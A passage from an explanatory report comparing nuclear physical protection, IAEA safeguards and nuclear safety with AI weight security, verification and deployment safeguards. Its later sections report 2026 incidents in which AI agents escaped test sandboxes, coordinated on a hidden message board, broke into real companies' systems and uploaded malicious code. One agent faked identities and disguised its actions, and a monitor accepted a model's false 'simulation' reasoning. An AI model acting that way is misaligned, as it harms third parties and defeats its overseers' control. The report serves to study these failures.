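Neither case shows how well a developer would withstand a foreign intelligence service, and the lack of a confirmed theft by such a service is weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, sophisticated intruders often stay in a network undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Two years later, experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked sharing information about incidents as the field's second most important task and wanted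 dedicated, trusted systems for it. Until such systems exist, a developer that discovers a theft has good commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

### A terabyte on its way out

The race between thieves and guards also applies to data. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. RAND estimated in 2024 that leading models were already in the terabytes. A thief would need about 22 hours to copy the one-terabyte weights over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

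Suppose the security team needs an hour to investigate an alarm and cut the connection. On the slow connection, an alarm at any time in the first 21 hours is early enough. On the fast one, even if a perfect sensor detected the first byte, the thief would finish copying 47 minutes before the team cut the connection. A better sensor cannot fix this, so the developer has to lengthen the delay or shorten the response.

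A limit on outgoing data lengthens the delay, as thicker steel does at the vault. Developers can also use software to cut a connection within seconds, an option nuclear guards lack. Even if cutting it off took one minute, an alarm in the first 12 minutes would be early enough on the fast connection. But every false alarm would interrupt the service for paying customers.

Limits on outgoing data are attractive because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At about four bytes per token, 100 megabits a second can carry roughly three million tokens a second, or 50 tokens a second to each of 60,000 people. A machine that serves only a few hundred people could have a much lower limit. However, images and video need far more bandwidth, and a large service eventually sends out a terabyte of legitimate data.

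The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful for prevention and would barely affect legitimate use. Others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

The arithmetic partly supports both sides, because a limit on outbound data prevents a quick theft but not a slow one. Like the technician who takes 50 grams a week, a thief could send the weights out at one megabit a second, hidden among ordinary traffic, and finish in about 93 days. Some intruders stay undiscovered long enough to make this possible. The thief could cut the time to a quarter by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality. A network limit doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, which is why RAND's SL4 also bans devices near the machines that store them.

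Limits on outgoing data are therefore useful mainly when combined with monitoring that can detect a slow leak. Regulators can also test them. The IAEA distinguishes prescriptive rules, such as a minimum height for fences, from performance-based ones, which require the operator to show that the whole system achieves a given result. RAND's lists of measures are closer to prescriptive rules. A performance-based rule for weights could require a developer to show that it can stop a staged theft before more than a small fraction of the file has left. The IAEA recommends fixing any failures to meet the prescriptive rules before running a full performance test, because such a test is expensive and unreliable at a site with obvious faults. The same order seems sensible for AI.

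### How far the resemblance goes

Plutonium and advanced model weights are both scarce because few organisations have the plants or data centres to make them. But weights become less scarce over time. RAND's study of know-how reports that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, if prices followed computing power, somebody could match an $80 million training run for about $10 million two years later. The developer can also end the scarcity at once by publishing the weights. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the Category I threshold can stay at 2 kg for decades, whereas the category assigned to a given model's weights would need regular revision, usually to a lower level of protection.

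Model weights are also harder to grade by danger. Two kilograms of plutonium are more dangerous than one, but a second copy of a model in the same vault adds no new capability, and a larger file isn't necessarily more dangerous. A regulator would have to grade weights by testing what the model can do. In 2024, RAND described the assessment of large-scale risks from models as a "nascent field". The results of such tests are much easier to dispute than a measurement of plutonium's mass, especially when the developer runs the tests.

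The most important difference is that weights can be copied. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, so accountants may discover the loss even if every alarm failed. Copying weights leaves the original unchanged, and an inventory would find nothing missing. Plutonium also gives off radiation that detectors can pick up at an exit, while an encrypted copy of the weights can look like any other encrypted data. The size of the file helps the defender, because RAND expects it to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A developer can also keep a register of authorised copies and search its own network for others, but it cannot search anyone else's. Records of who had access to the weights and how much data left the network are therefore more useful than counts of what remains.

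If police recover stolen plutonium before anyone uses it, they have largely undone the theft. The IAEA has a separate set of recommendations on material that has escaped regulatory control. If police seized the computers of someone who had stolen model weights, they could never be sure that no other copy existed. The thief could also sell the weights to any number of people and still have them. These differences are a reason to demand stronger protection for weights than for a similarly dangerous physical asset.

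Weights are used more like the plutonium at the MOX plant, which people handle every day, than like plutonium that a government can leave in a vault for years. A developer earns money from weights only while they are running, often on many machines that serve customers over the internet around the clock. Researchers need access too, and some customers want to run the model on their own premises. This constant use also seems to make weights harder to protect than plutonium in a vault.

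But the AI developer also has an advantage in this respect. The fuel plant has to send its plutonium out to a reactor, while the developer can supply a model's answers without the weights ever leaving. RAND noted that most uses do not require people to read the full weights, so a developer can put a narrow interface between users and the file. The interface is not a perfect barrier, because RAND's list of attack routes includes distillation and prompts that trick the system into running an attacker's code. Both attacks come through the interface that customers use, so it matters for weight protection as well as for deployment rules.

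Finally, stolen weights take less work to use than stolen plutonium, which a thief still has to build into a weapon with explosives, metalworking and a design that works. To run the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture and suitable computers. Removing the model's misuse protections is a smaller task than building a bomb or training a model. Causing harm may still take more work, since a thief who gets instructions for making a pathogen still has to make it. The computers are a modest obstacle. Just holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A government or a large company would already have those, but a lone hobbyist might spend more on them than on the theft.

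## How do IAEA safeguards detect diversion, and could AI have an equivalent?

IAEA safeguards are meant to detect diversion by the state itself, such as a minister having plutonium from the MOX plant sent to a military laboratory and recorded as processing losses. The plant's fences and guards protect against thieves, but not against this.

### From declaration to inspection

IAEA safeguards start with a government's own account of its nuclear plants and material. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces this practice to 1969, when the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. At that plant, in West Valley, New York, inspectors mostly watched the operator's staff take measurements and wrote down the readings. Today a government declares the design of each plant, lists the nuclear material in it and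 reports later changes.

Inspectors then check the declaration. They compare the government's reports with the plant's records, count and weigh containers, measure the radiation coming from them, and send small samples to a laboratory in Austria.

They don't have to measure everything. Suppose a vault holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the government has emptied four of them to obtain 8 kg. The IAEA uses a formula to decide how many cans to check:

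n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of cans, D is the number that a cheat would have to empty, and β is the highest chance of missing every emptied can that the inspectors will accept. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1 and the formula gives a sample of 88 cans. The formula assumes that an inspector who measures an empty can will notice. If the government had instead taken 40 grams from every can, inspectors could discover the theft by measuring any one can, but only with an instrument that could reliably detect a 2% shortfall.

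Seals and cameras help keep inspectors' measurements valid between visits. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, either through unique markings or through an electronic circuit that logs each opening. Cameras and radiation detectors run unattended, and some send their data to the IAEA. If a can that inspectors measured last year is still under an intact seal, they don't need to measure it again. A broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing, but inspectors have to measure again to find out.

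At the MOX plant, the minister's false entry is in the waste records. An inspector who measured the waste drums might find that they lacked the plutonium the records list. But waste is hard to measure. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 25% at a separate waste store, compared with 0.5% at a plant that makes plutonium fuel, so recording diverted plutonium as waste is a sensible way to hide it.

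### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The figure, which allows for manufacturing losses, is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more). Moore (2025) warns in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often mistake this quantity for the minimum needed for a bomb.

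Inspectors also have timeliness goals, which Lyman (2005) lists in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* These goals depend on conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide or MOX | 1 month |
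| Unirradiated highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built its secret workshops and tested the other parts of the weapon. If it has, inspectors who meet the one-month goal could still discover that plutonium is missing after the state has made the metal parts. The IAEA may also allow itself more time in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

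The strictest physical protection starts at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235, much less than a significant quantity. Guarding less than a bomb's worth makes sense because thieves could combine material from several thefts. A significant quantity, by contrast, helps determine how often inspectors visit a government that already owns the material.

The threshold also depends on who is assumed to be building the weapon. According to Moore, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg, because their assumptions differ. Adopting the lower figure would require about twice as many inspections, and the IAEA is already short of money. The 8 kg threshold therefore reflects budgets and politics as well as physics.

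### Why the books cannot show a missing bomb

The core of safeguards is a sum that any warehouse manager would recognise:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Say the MOX plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and ends it with 445 kg. The unaccounted material is 400 + 1,000 − 950 − 445 = 5 kg.

If the plant handled only sealed items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the discrepancy should be zero, and any other figure would call for an investigation. But with powders and liquids, some of the powder sticks to equipment and every measurement is slightly wrong. With the 0.5% error that the IAEA expects at such a plant, a discrepancy of about 5 kg on 1,000 kg of throughput is ordinary, but it would also appear if somebody had taken 5 kg.

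The uncertainty in a plant's material balance grows with the amount of material it handles. The IAEA still gives 1% as the measurement error for reprocessing plants. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the standard deviation of the annual balance is then 80 kg. Even if nobody takes anything, the unaccounted figure will be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three.

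To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. If the government takes 8 kg, the expected discrepancy rises from zero to 8 kg, a tenth of a standard deviation, and the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to about 6%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the government would have to take 3.29 standard deviations, or 263 kg, which is about 33 significant quantities.

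Lyman recounts that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation in 1990 for the Rokkasho plant in Japan and got 246 kg. To detect 8 kg with the same confidence on an annual balance, the plant would have to cut its measurement error to about 0.03%.

Taking stock more often helps, but not enough. If the plant did so every month, each balance would cover 667 kg of throughput, and the detectable loss would be about 22 kg, assuming the error stayed at 1%. The government could also take the 8 kg in twelve small portions.

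Real plants have had discrepancies of this size. By 1994, a plutonium fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment, but its instruments could measure such residue only to within about 15%, so the IAEA could not exclude the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg by November 1996. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The safeguards staff were the first people at the plant to notice an anomaly, but it took them about eight months.

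Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, cites these cases to argue that the IAEA has been too tolerant of unresolved discrepancies. The cases are old, and instruments have improved since. But the arithmetic for a large plant follows from the IAEA's own figure for measurement error, and it explains why inspectors do not rely on the plant's accounts alone. At a German reprocessing plant that produced only about 300 kg of plutonium a year, inspectors were on duty or on call around the clock. They learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so nobody was measuring the plutonium in undissolved particles. Inspectors on site can discover problems like this, which would appear in the material balance only as an unexplained difference.

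### Iraq and the undeclared plant

All these methods test whether a declaration is correct, but a government can also leave things out of it. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but ran a secret weapons programme, discovered in 1991, outside its declared activities. Inspectors could have accounted for all the nuclear material at every declared site and still missed the programme.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to verify that countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could carry out some of the measures under its existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, which countries grant by accepting the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. These countries must report on more of their activities, including uranium mining, nuclear research and trade in nuclear equipment. They must also let inspectors visit more places, sometimes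 at a few hours' notice. By the end of 2025, 144 countries had a protocol in force.

Inspectors may also wipe surfaces with clean cloths and analyse the dust. Particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across can show what kind of uranium or plutonium people once handled in a room. This can work even after the equipment has gone, because the particles are difficult to clean up.

The protocol makes it harder, but not impossible, to hide nuclear activities. According to Lyman, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the extra authority was not enough to guarantee that the agency would find them all.

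### Iran and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel and the United States began a 12-day bombing campaign that day. Inspectors have still not seen the plant, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA told its member states in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

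The agency has also lost track of Iran's most sensitive uranium. Inspectors have not verified it since the bombing in June 2025, although IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. The agency estimates the stock at 440.9 kg, enriched to as much as 60%, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That is up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. The IAEA's director general has warned that it could be enough for up to ten bombs.

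The estimate dates from 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Inspectors therefore have an opening stock for the material balance but no later data. If they return, they will have to find and measure the material again before they can calculate a meaningful balance.

Inspectors' access to other sites has been intermittent. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many facilities that the attacks had not damaged. The United States and Israel struck Iran again on 28 February 2026. In November 2026 Associated Press mentioned inspections only at the Bushehr power station, most recently in September.

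Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also worried that confidential information about its nuclear programme might be misused. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

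The IAEA has a legal right to inspect, but a state can evidently still keep its inspectors out. Their exclusion is a warning sign, though other governments can't learn from it what is happening inside. Iran has its own reasons for citing the risk of attack, but any government that opened its largest data centres to foreign inspectors might fear that their reports would help an enemy choose targets.

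In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the bombing of Iran, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that an inspectorate needs access and credibility, and that the IAEA largely had both. Hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but other governments still have to decide what to do with an inspector's findings, and the war happened anyway. Inspectors could measure enrichment much more easily than they could establish whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, a point on which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed. Brundage thinks it plausible that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran could have prevented the crisis had it survived.

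### What could an AI inspector count?

An AI inspector could not use the material balance to detect diversion of model weights. Suppose a developer registers ten copies of a model, makes two more, deletes one and has eleven at the end of the year. The balance is 10 + 2 − 1 − 11 = 0. If the developer's government secretly orders another copy for a military laboratory, the balance is still zero because all eleven registered copies are still there.

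Computer chips are more like plutonium, because a chip moved to a secret site is missing from its original one. Inspectors can also count chips individually, without the measurement error that occurs at reprocessing plants, so any unexplained difference in the count is a reason to investigate.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting with such a count. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none were removed. Governments could do this immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in. Later, chips could instead prove roughly where they are by how quickly they answer servers around the world. Inspectors would then need less access, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

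Counting chips doesn't show how they are used. A government could leave every chip in place and use them for a forbidden training run, much as it could secretly make plutonium in a declared reactor. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest "compute accounting". The data centre's operator keeps a record of its work, a verifier checks samples of that record, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

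As a hypothetical example, suppose countries agree to ban training runs above 10^25 operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A forbidden run would need about 6.9 million. If the verifier can confirm how 95% of those hours were used, 360,000 chip-hours a month remain unexplained. The operator would need about 19 months to complete a forbidden run using only those unexplained hours, but twenty such data centres working together could complete one in a month.

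The reprocessing plant has the same weakness, since a small percentage of a very large total is enough to matter. Scher and Thiergart think that training spread over many sites is one of the main difficulties, and that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small groups of chips. More efficient training methods would make the problem worse, because the same number of unexplained chip-hours would produce a more capable model every year.

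Checking declared computation is also harder than weighing a can of nuclear material. A verifier could repeat part of the computation and compare the results, but this would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code. Measuring electricity use would reveal less to the verifier. Nuclear inspectors similarly measure a research reactor's heat output to see whether it could have made undeclared plutonium. But Scher and Thiergart expect power readings alone to be a poor guide to what chips are doing if a capable state is trying to deceive the verifier.

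They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry enough data to answer users' questions but not enough for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. Another proposal is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research.

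Some agreements might concern what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. Hardware that runs only code both sides have approved could help, although existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. Even if inspectors had the right model, they would lack reliable tests for many of the properties governments care about.

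An undeclared data centre would be AI's version of the Iraqi problem. Computing leaves no residue comparable to uranium dust, so inspectors could not swab a wall to learn what somebody had trained there. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden buildings. Brundage considers computing supply chains much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacture of advanced chips and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the most advanced machines for making them. This concentration makes new chips easier to track, but it helps less with chips that buyers already have, which inspectors would need to find before they could establish an opening stock.

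Timing may be a greater problem. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, so that other governments would have time to act. Brundage suggests that the equivalent interval in AI could be months or, for some important changes, hours, minutes or even seconds. A monthly inspection might catch a long training run, but it would come too late if a government could remove a model's restrictions in an afternoon.

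### Which tools could come first?

The most systematic comparison between IAEA methods and AI is Krawec (2026), *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Krawec listed 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and grouped them by whether the information comes from the state's reports, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as news and trade data. For each tool, Krawec looked for a counterpart in model development and in computing, then considered how technically difficult the counterpart would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing and able to run it, and whether it could begin within a year. The paper takes no position on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI".

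Krawec rates a public database of AI developments as highly feasible. An internal IAEA system gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and passes them to analysts, who spend five minutes to an hour a day checking them. An AI version could track model releases, research, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without government or company permission.

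Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI developers could likewise publish more about incidents, outside audits and the results of attempts to break their models' protections. Many already publish some of this in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, but they can stop when the information becomes embarrassing.

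Krawec thinks a compulsory inventory is a sound idea but gives it a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one. Nuclear operators have to list all the material at a site, with its type, quantity, form and location. Krawec's equivalent for AI is a confidential list of the chips, servers, memory and networking equipment in a data centre.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements of how easily somebody could introduce each tool, not how well it would detect cheating. A ranking by ability to detect cheating might be almost the reverse. A public database is easy to start because nobody has to consent to it, but for the same reason it contains only information that is already public. The IAEA uses its own database to check declarations and inspection results, and an AI database would at first have few of either to check. Krawec recommends developing all three sources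 of information so that investigators can compare them. Until somebody can demand an inventory, though, such a system would be better at finding oddities in public information than at verifying that a promise had been kept.

### Checking the lawful holder

Weight protection guards the developer against theft, and rules on misuse mainly cover what customers do. But the developer, or the government that controls it, may break its own commitments. It could train a model larger than an agreement permits, or use an approved model for a forbidden purpose, without any theft of weights and perhaps without a customer. Brundage gives the example of a company that disables a critical safety feature because it is slowing an effort to automate AI research. A law that divided AI security into weight protection and rules for customers could miss all of these cases.

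Nuclear safeguards on lawful holders have two layers. A national authority keeps accounts of the material that operators hold, and the IAEA checks that authority's declarations. A domestic AI regulator could provide the first layer by inspecting developers' records of training and internal use. Scher and Thiergart note that many of their mechanisms would also work for domestic rules. The second layer is necessary only when governments have made promises to one another, because a national regulator cannot credibly certify that its own government is not cheating.

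Scher and Thiergart accept that the second layer might not be needed, at least for a while. If export controls on chips and very strong protection of weights kept the most advanced AI in the United States, the American government could control it through domestic law. Strong weight protection would also make international inspection more useful, because inspectors can monitor how a model is used only if all its copies stay in places they can watch. In that respect, it would serve the same purpose as seals on plutonium. But a government can order its own security system to let copies out, so inspectors would need their own way to check what leaves the facility.

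## How does nuclear safety work, and does it cover the abuse of a deployed model?

Physical protection and IAEA safeguards exist because somebody might want to take or misuse nuclear material, whereas nuclear safety applies even if everyone at the plant is honest. Nuclear safety seems the most likely source of ideas for deployment rules because it governs a plant while it is running, and a developer likewise has to prevent harm from a deployed model without switching it off.

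### A licence to operate

Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the organisation that runs a nuclear plant has prime responsibility for its safety and cannot delegate it. Designers and contractors have duties too, but the operator of the MOX plant stays responsible even if another firm built the faulty ventilation system.

Before opening a plant, the operator must also convince a regulator that the protective measures are adequate. To do so, it works out how the plant will behave normally, how it could fail and what would happen then. The regulator must be independent of the operator and have enough legal power, expertise and money to refuse permission.

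Much of this work concerns design basis accidents, which the plant must withstand without an unacceptable release of radiation. At the MOX plant, one such accident might be a fire in a sealed cabinet of plutonium powder. The operator would assume that the cabinet was full and that one of its two extraction fans had broken down, then show that the filters would still hold back the plutonium. Operators must also plan for some worse accidents. They can use realistic assumptions for these instead of pessimistic ones, but must still keep the projected release within limits.

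According to the IAEA's advisory groups on safety and security, the operator derives the design basis accidents and the regulator reviews them, while the government defines the design basis threat. This makes sense because the plant's engineers know its equipment better than the government does, but they don't know which terrorist groups are buying explosives.

Even after a plant is licensed, its operator repeats the safety assessment when equipment ages, when it modifies the plant, or when new technology or experience gives it a reason to. The operator also has to study accidents and near misses, including relevant ones at other plants, and act on what it learns. The IAEA's Safety Group explained that safety specialists therefore generally favour openness about incidents, so that an accident at one plant doesn't happen again at another.

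AI developers follow a similar sequence but largely judge their own work. They test a model for dangerous abilities before release, add protections against misuse, monitor customers and publish reports on some incidents. For example, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex after tests and a review that included the company's own Safety Advisory Group (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A nuclear operator would also have needed an outside regulator's approval.

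### Layers of defence

Nuclear engineers assume that any protective measure may fail, so they put several independent ones in a row. They call this defence in depth. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) uses five levels, for which deployed models have rough counterparts:

| Level | At a nuclear plant | For a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent failures | Careful design, trained staff | Refusal training, testing before release |
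| 2. Notice and correct abnormal operation | Instruments, automatic controls | Filters, monitoring of accounts |
| 3. Control a design basis accident | Emergency cooling, containment | Blocking an agent's action and ending its task |
| 4. Limit a severe accident | Emergency equipment and procedures | Withdrawing the model |
| 5. Protect people outside | Shelter, evacuation | Warning victims and helping them repair the damage |

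Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a third-level measure, a program the company built to monitor in real time for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The fifth level is much weaker for AI because a developer cannot take back instructions for a weapon once a user has read them, whereas officials can move people away from a radioactive plume.

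Layers help most when they fail independently. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. Adding a second pump that is equally reliable and fails independently would reduce the chance of losing both to one in 10,000. But if 5% of the failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood, the chance is about one in 1,700. A third identical pump would only reduce the chance of losing them all to about one in 2,000, because the flood would disable that one too.

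In 2011 a tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan flooded backup generators for several reactors at once. Operators and regulators around the world then re-examined whether their plants could withstand extreme floods and earthquakes.

### Pumps and saboteurs

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail by counting failures at many plants over many years. Safety assessments therefore often combine expert judgement with probabilities. Security analysts find it much harder to use probabilities, according to the IAEA's Safety Group. A saboteur who learns that a plant has a spare pump will plan to destroy both, whereas having a spare does not make accidental pump failures more frequent.

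Security analysts have started to borrow probabilistic methods from safety. The calculation for the plutonium vault is one example. It gives the guards' chance of stopping a specified attack, but not how often thieves will attack or whether they will choose that route.

A deployed model faces both accidents and deliberate attacks. Most users are honest, and a developer can measure how often the model gives them a harmful answer by mistake. Other users try to defeat the model's protections. If one of them finds wording that gets past these protections and posts it online, thousands of people can use it that day, whereas a worn pump at one nuclear plant does not make pumps elsewhere fail. The protections' past failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how well they will work next week, although the developer can also fix them for every customer at once.

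### The nuclear classifier in numbers

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is one protective layer with published error rates. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment before helping to build the classifier. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs. The list resembles a design basis threat in that the government supplied what a private company would not know about the danger.

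The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its customers' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts instead of real examples. Anthropic generated hundreds of these prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. The two organisations then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

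The classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms, so its only errors were missed weapons prompts. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The missed prompts were therefore 5.2% of the weapons prompts and 3.8% of the whole test, so weapons prompts must have made up about 73% of the test (0.038 ÷ 0.052).

Dangerous conversations are far rarer in real traffic than in the test, which makes false alarms more important. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95. If it also wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only 9% of its flags would be correct. The test was too small to rule out that false-alarm rate. Even 100 harmless prompts without a false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

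Anthropic runs the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic. When the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about the Middle East, a second program that reviews several flagged conversations together corrected the mistake, as another layer would in nuclear safety, and identified them as discussions of the news.

The effect of the 5.2% miss rate depends on how a developer uses the classifier. Suppose it blocks individual messages, and a user tries 20 versions of a question, each with an independent 5.2% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one does is about 66%. But if the developer uses the classifier to find suspicious accounts, the same 20 attempts would almost certainly expose the user.

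Both calculations no longer hold if the user finds wording that reliably evades the classifier. We can learn little about that risk from a set of prompts written in advance. Anthropic's own testers later sent Claude deliberately dangerous prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is encouraging, but the testers didn't know the classifier was running, so they weren't trying to evade it.

### The break-ins of 2026

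Developers' own tests have led to incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out of cybersecurity tests that had no authorised internet access. Agents that were supposed to work separately left one another messages on an improvised board, found ways onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers to their test problems. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the board were among these. OpenAI called the episode evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

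A nuclear regulator would look closely at the weeks before the break-in. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July were unaware of the board or of its importance. Their team fixed several weaknesses, rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board. The May observation was an accident precursor, which nuclear operators must analyse to prevent a recurrence.

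OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI's disclosure led another developer to discover incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden, which is the main purpose of sharing incident reports in nuclear safety.

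In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic first called the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it concluded instead that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

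The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw more deceptive behaviour in a test that deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless when challenged. The programmer refused the code. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it had not revisited this judgement quickly enough, which is the kind of mistake periodic reassessment is meant to catch.

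Google was among the last large developers to disclose a lapse (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). It confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Google said it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment and that Gemini stopped after determining that the companies were real (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). The testing company Irregular, which had also worked with Anthropic, had given a fictional target a name that overlapped with a real internet domain.

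These incidents are hard to turn into a failure rate. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was about one in 12. When Anthropic recreated a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A pump's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but engineers usually know which conditions to test. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and also gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

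Anthropic also checked which protections would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the attack was only a simulation. The model and its monitor failed for the same reason, as two pumps can when one flood disables both.

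### Six events, three nuclear tasks

The break-ins are one of six events that rules for AI might have to cover. The table gives the nuclear task that fits each event best, followed by the best alternative:

| Event | Closest task | Best alternative | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets weapons help by jailbreaking | Security | Safety | Nobody steals or damages anything |
| Hidden text hijacks an agent | Security | Safety | The attack arrives in material the agent is meant to read |
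| A licensed customer turns to forbidden use | Security | IAEA safeguards | The customer never holds the weights |
| A model errs without an attacker | Safety | Security | Some errors are part of normal operation |
| A developer breaks its own commitments | Safety | IAEA safeguards | The developer wrote the commitments |
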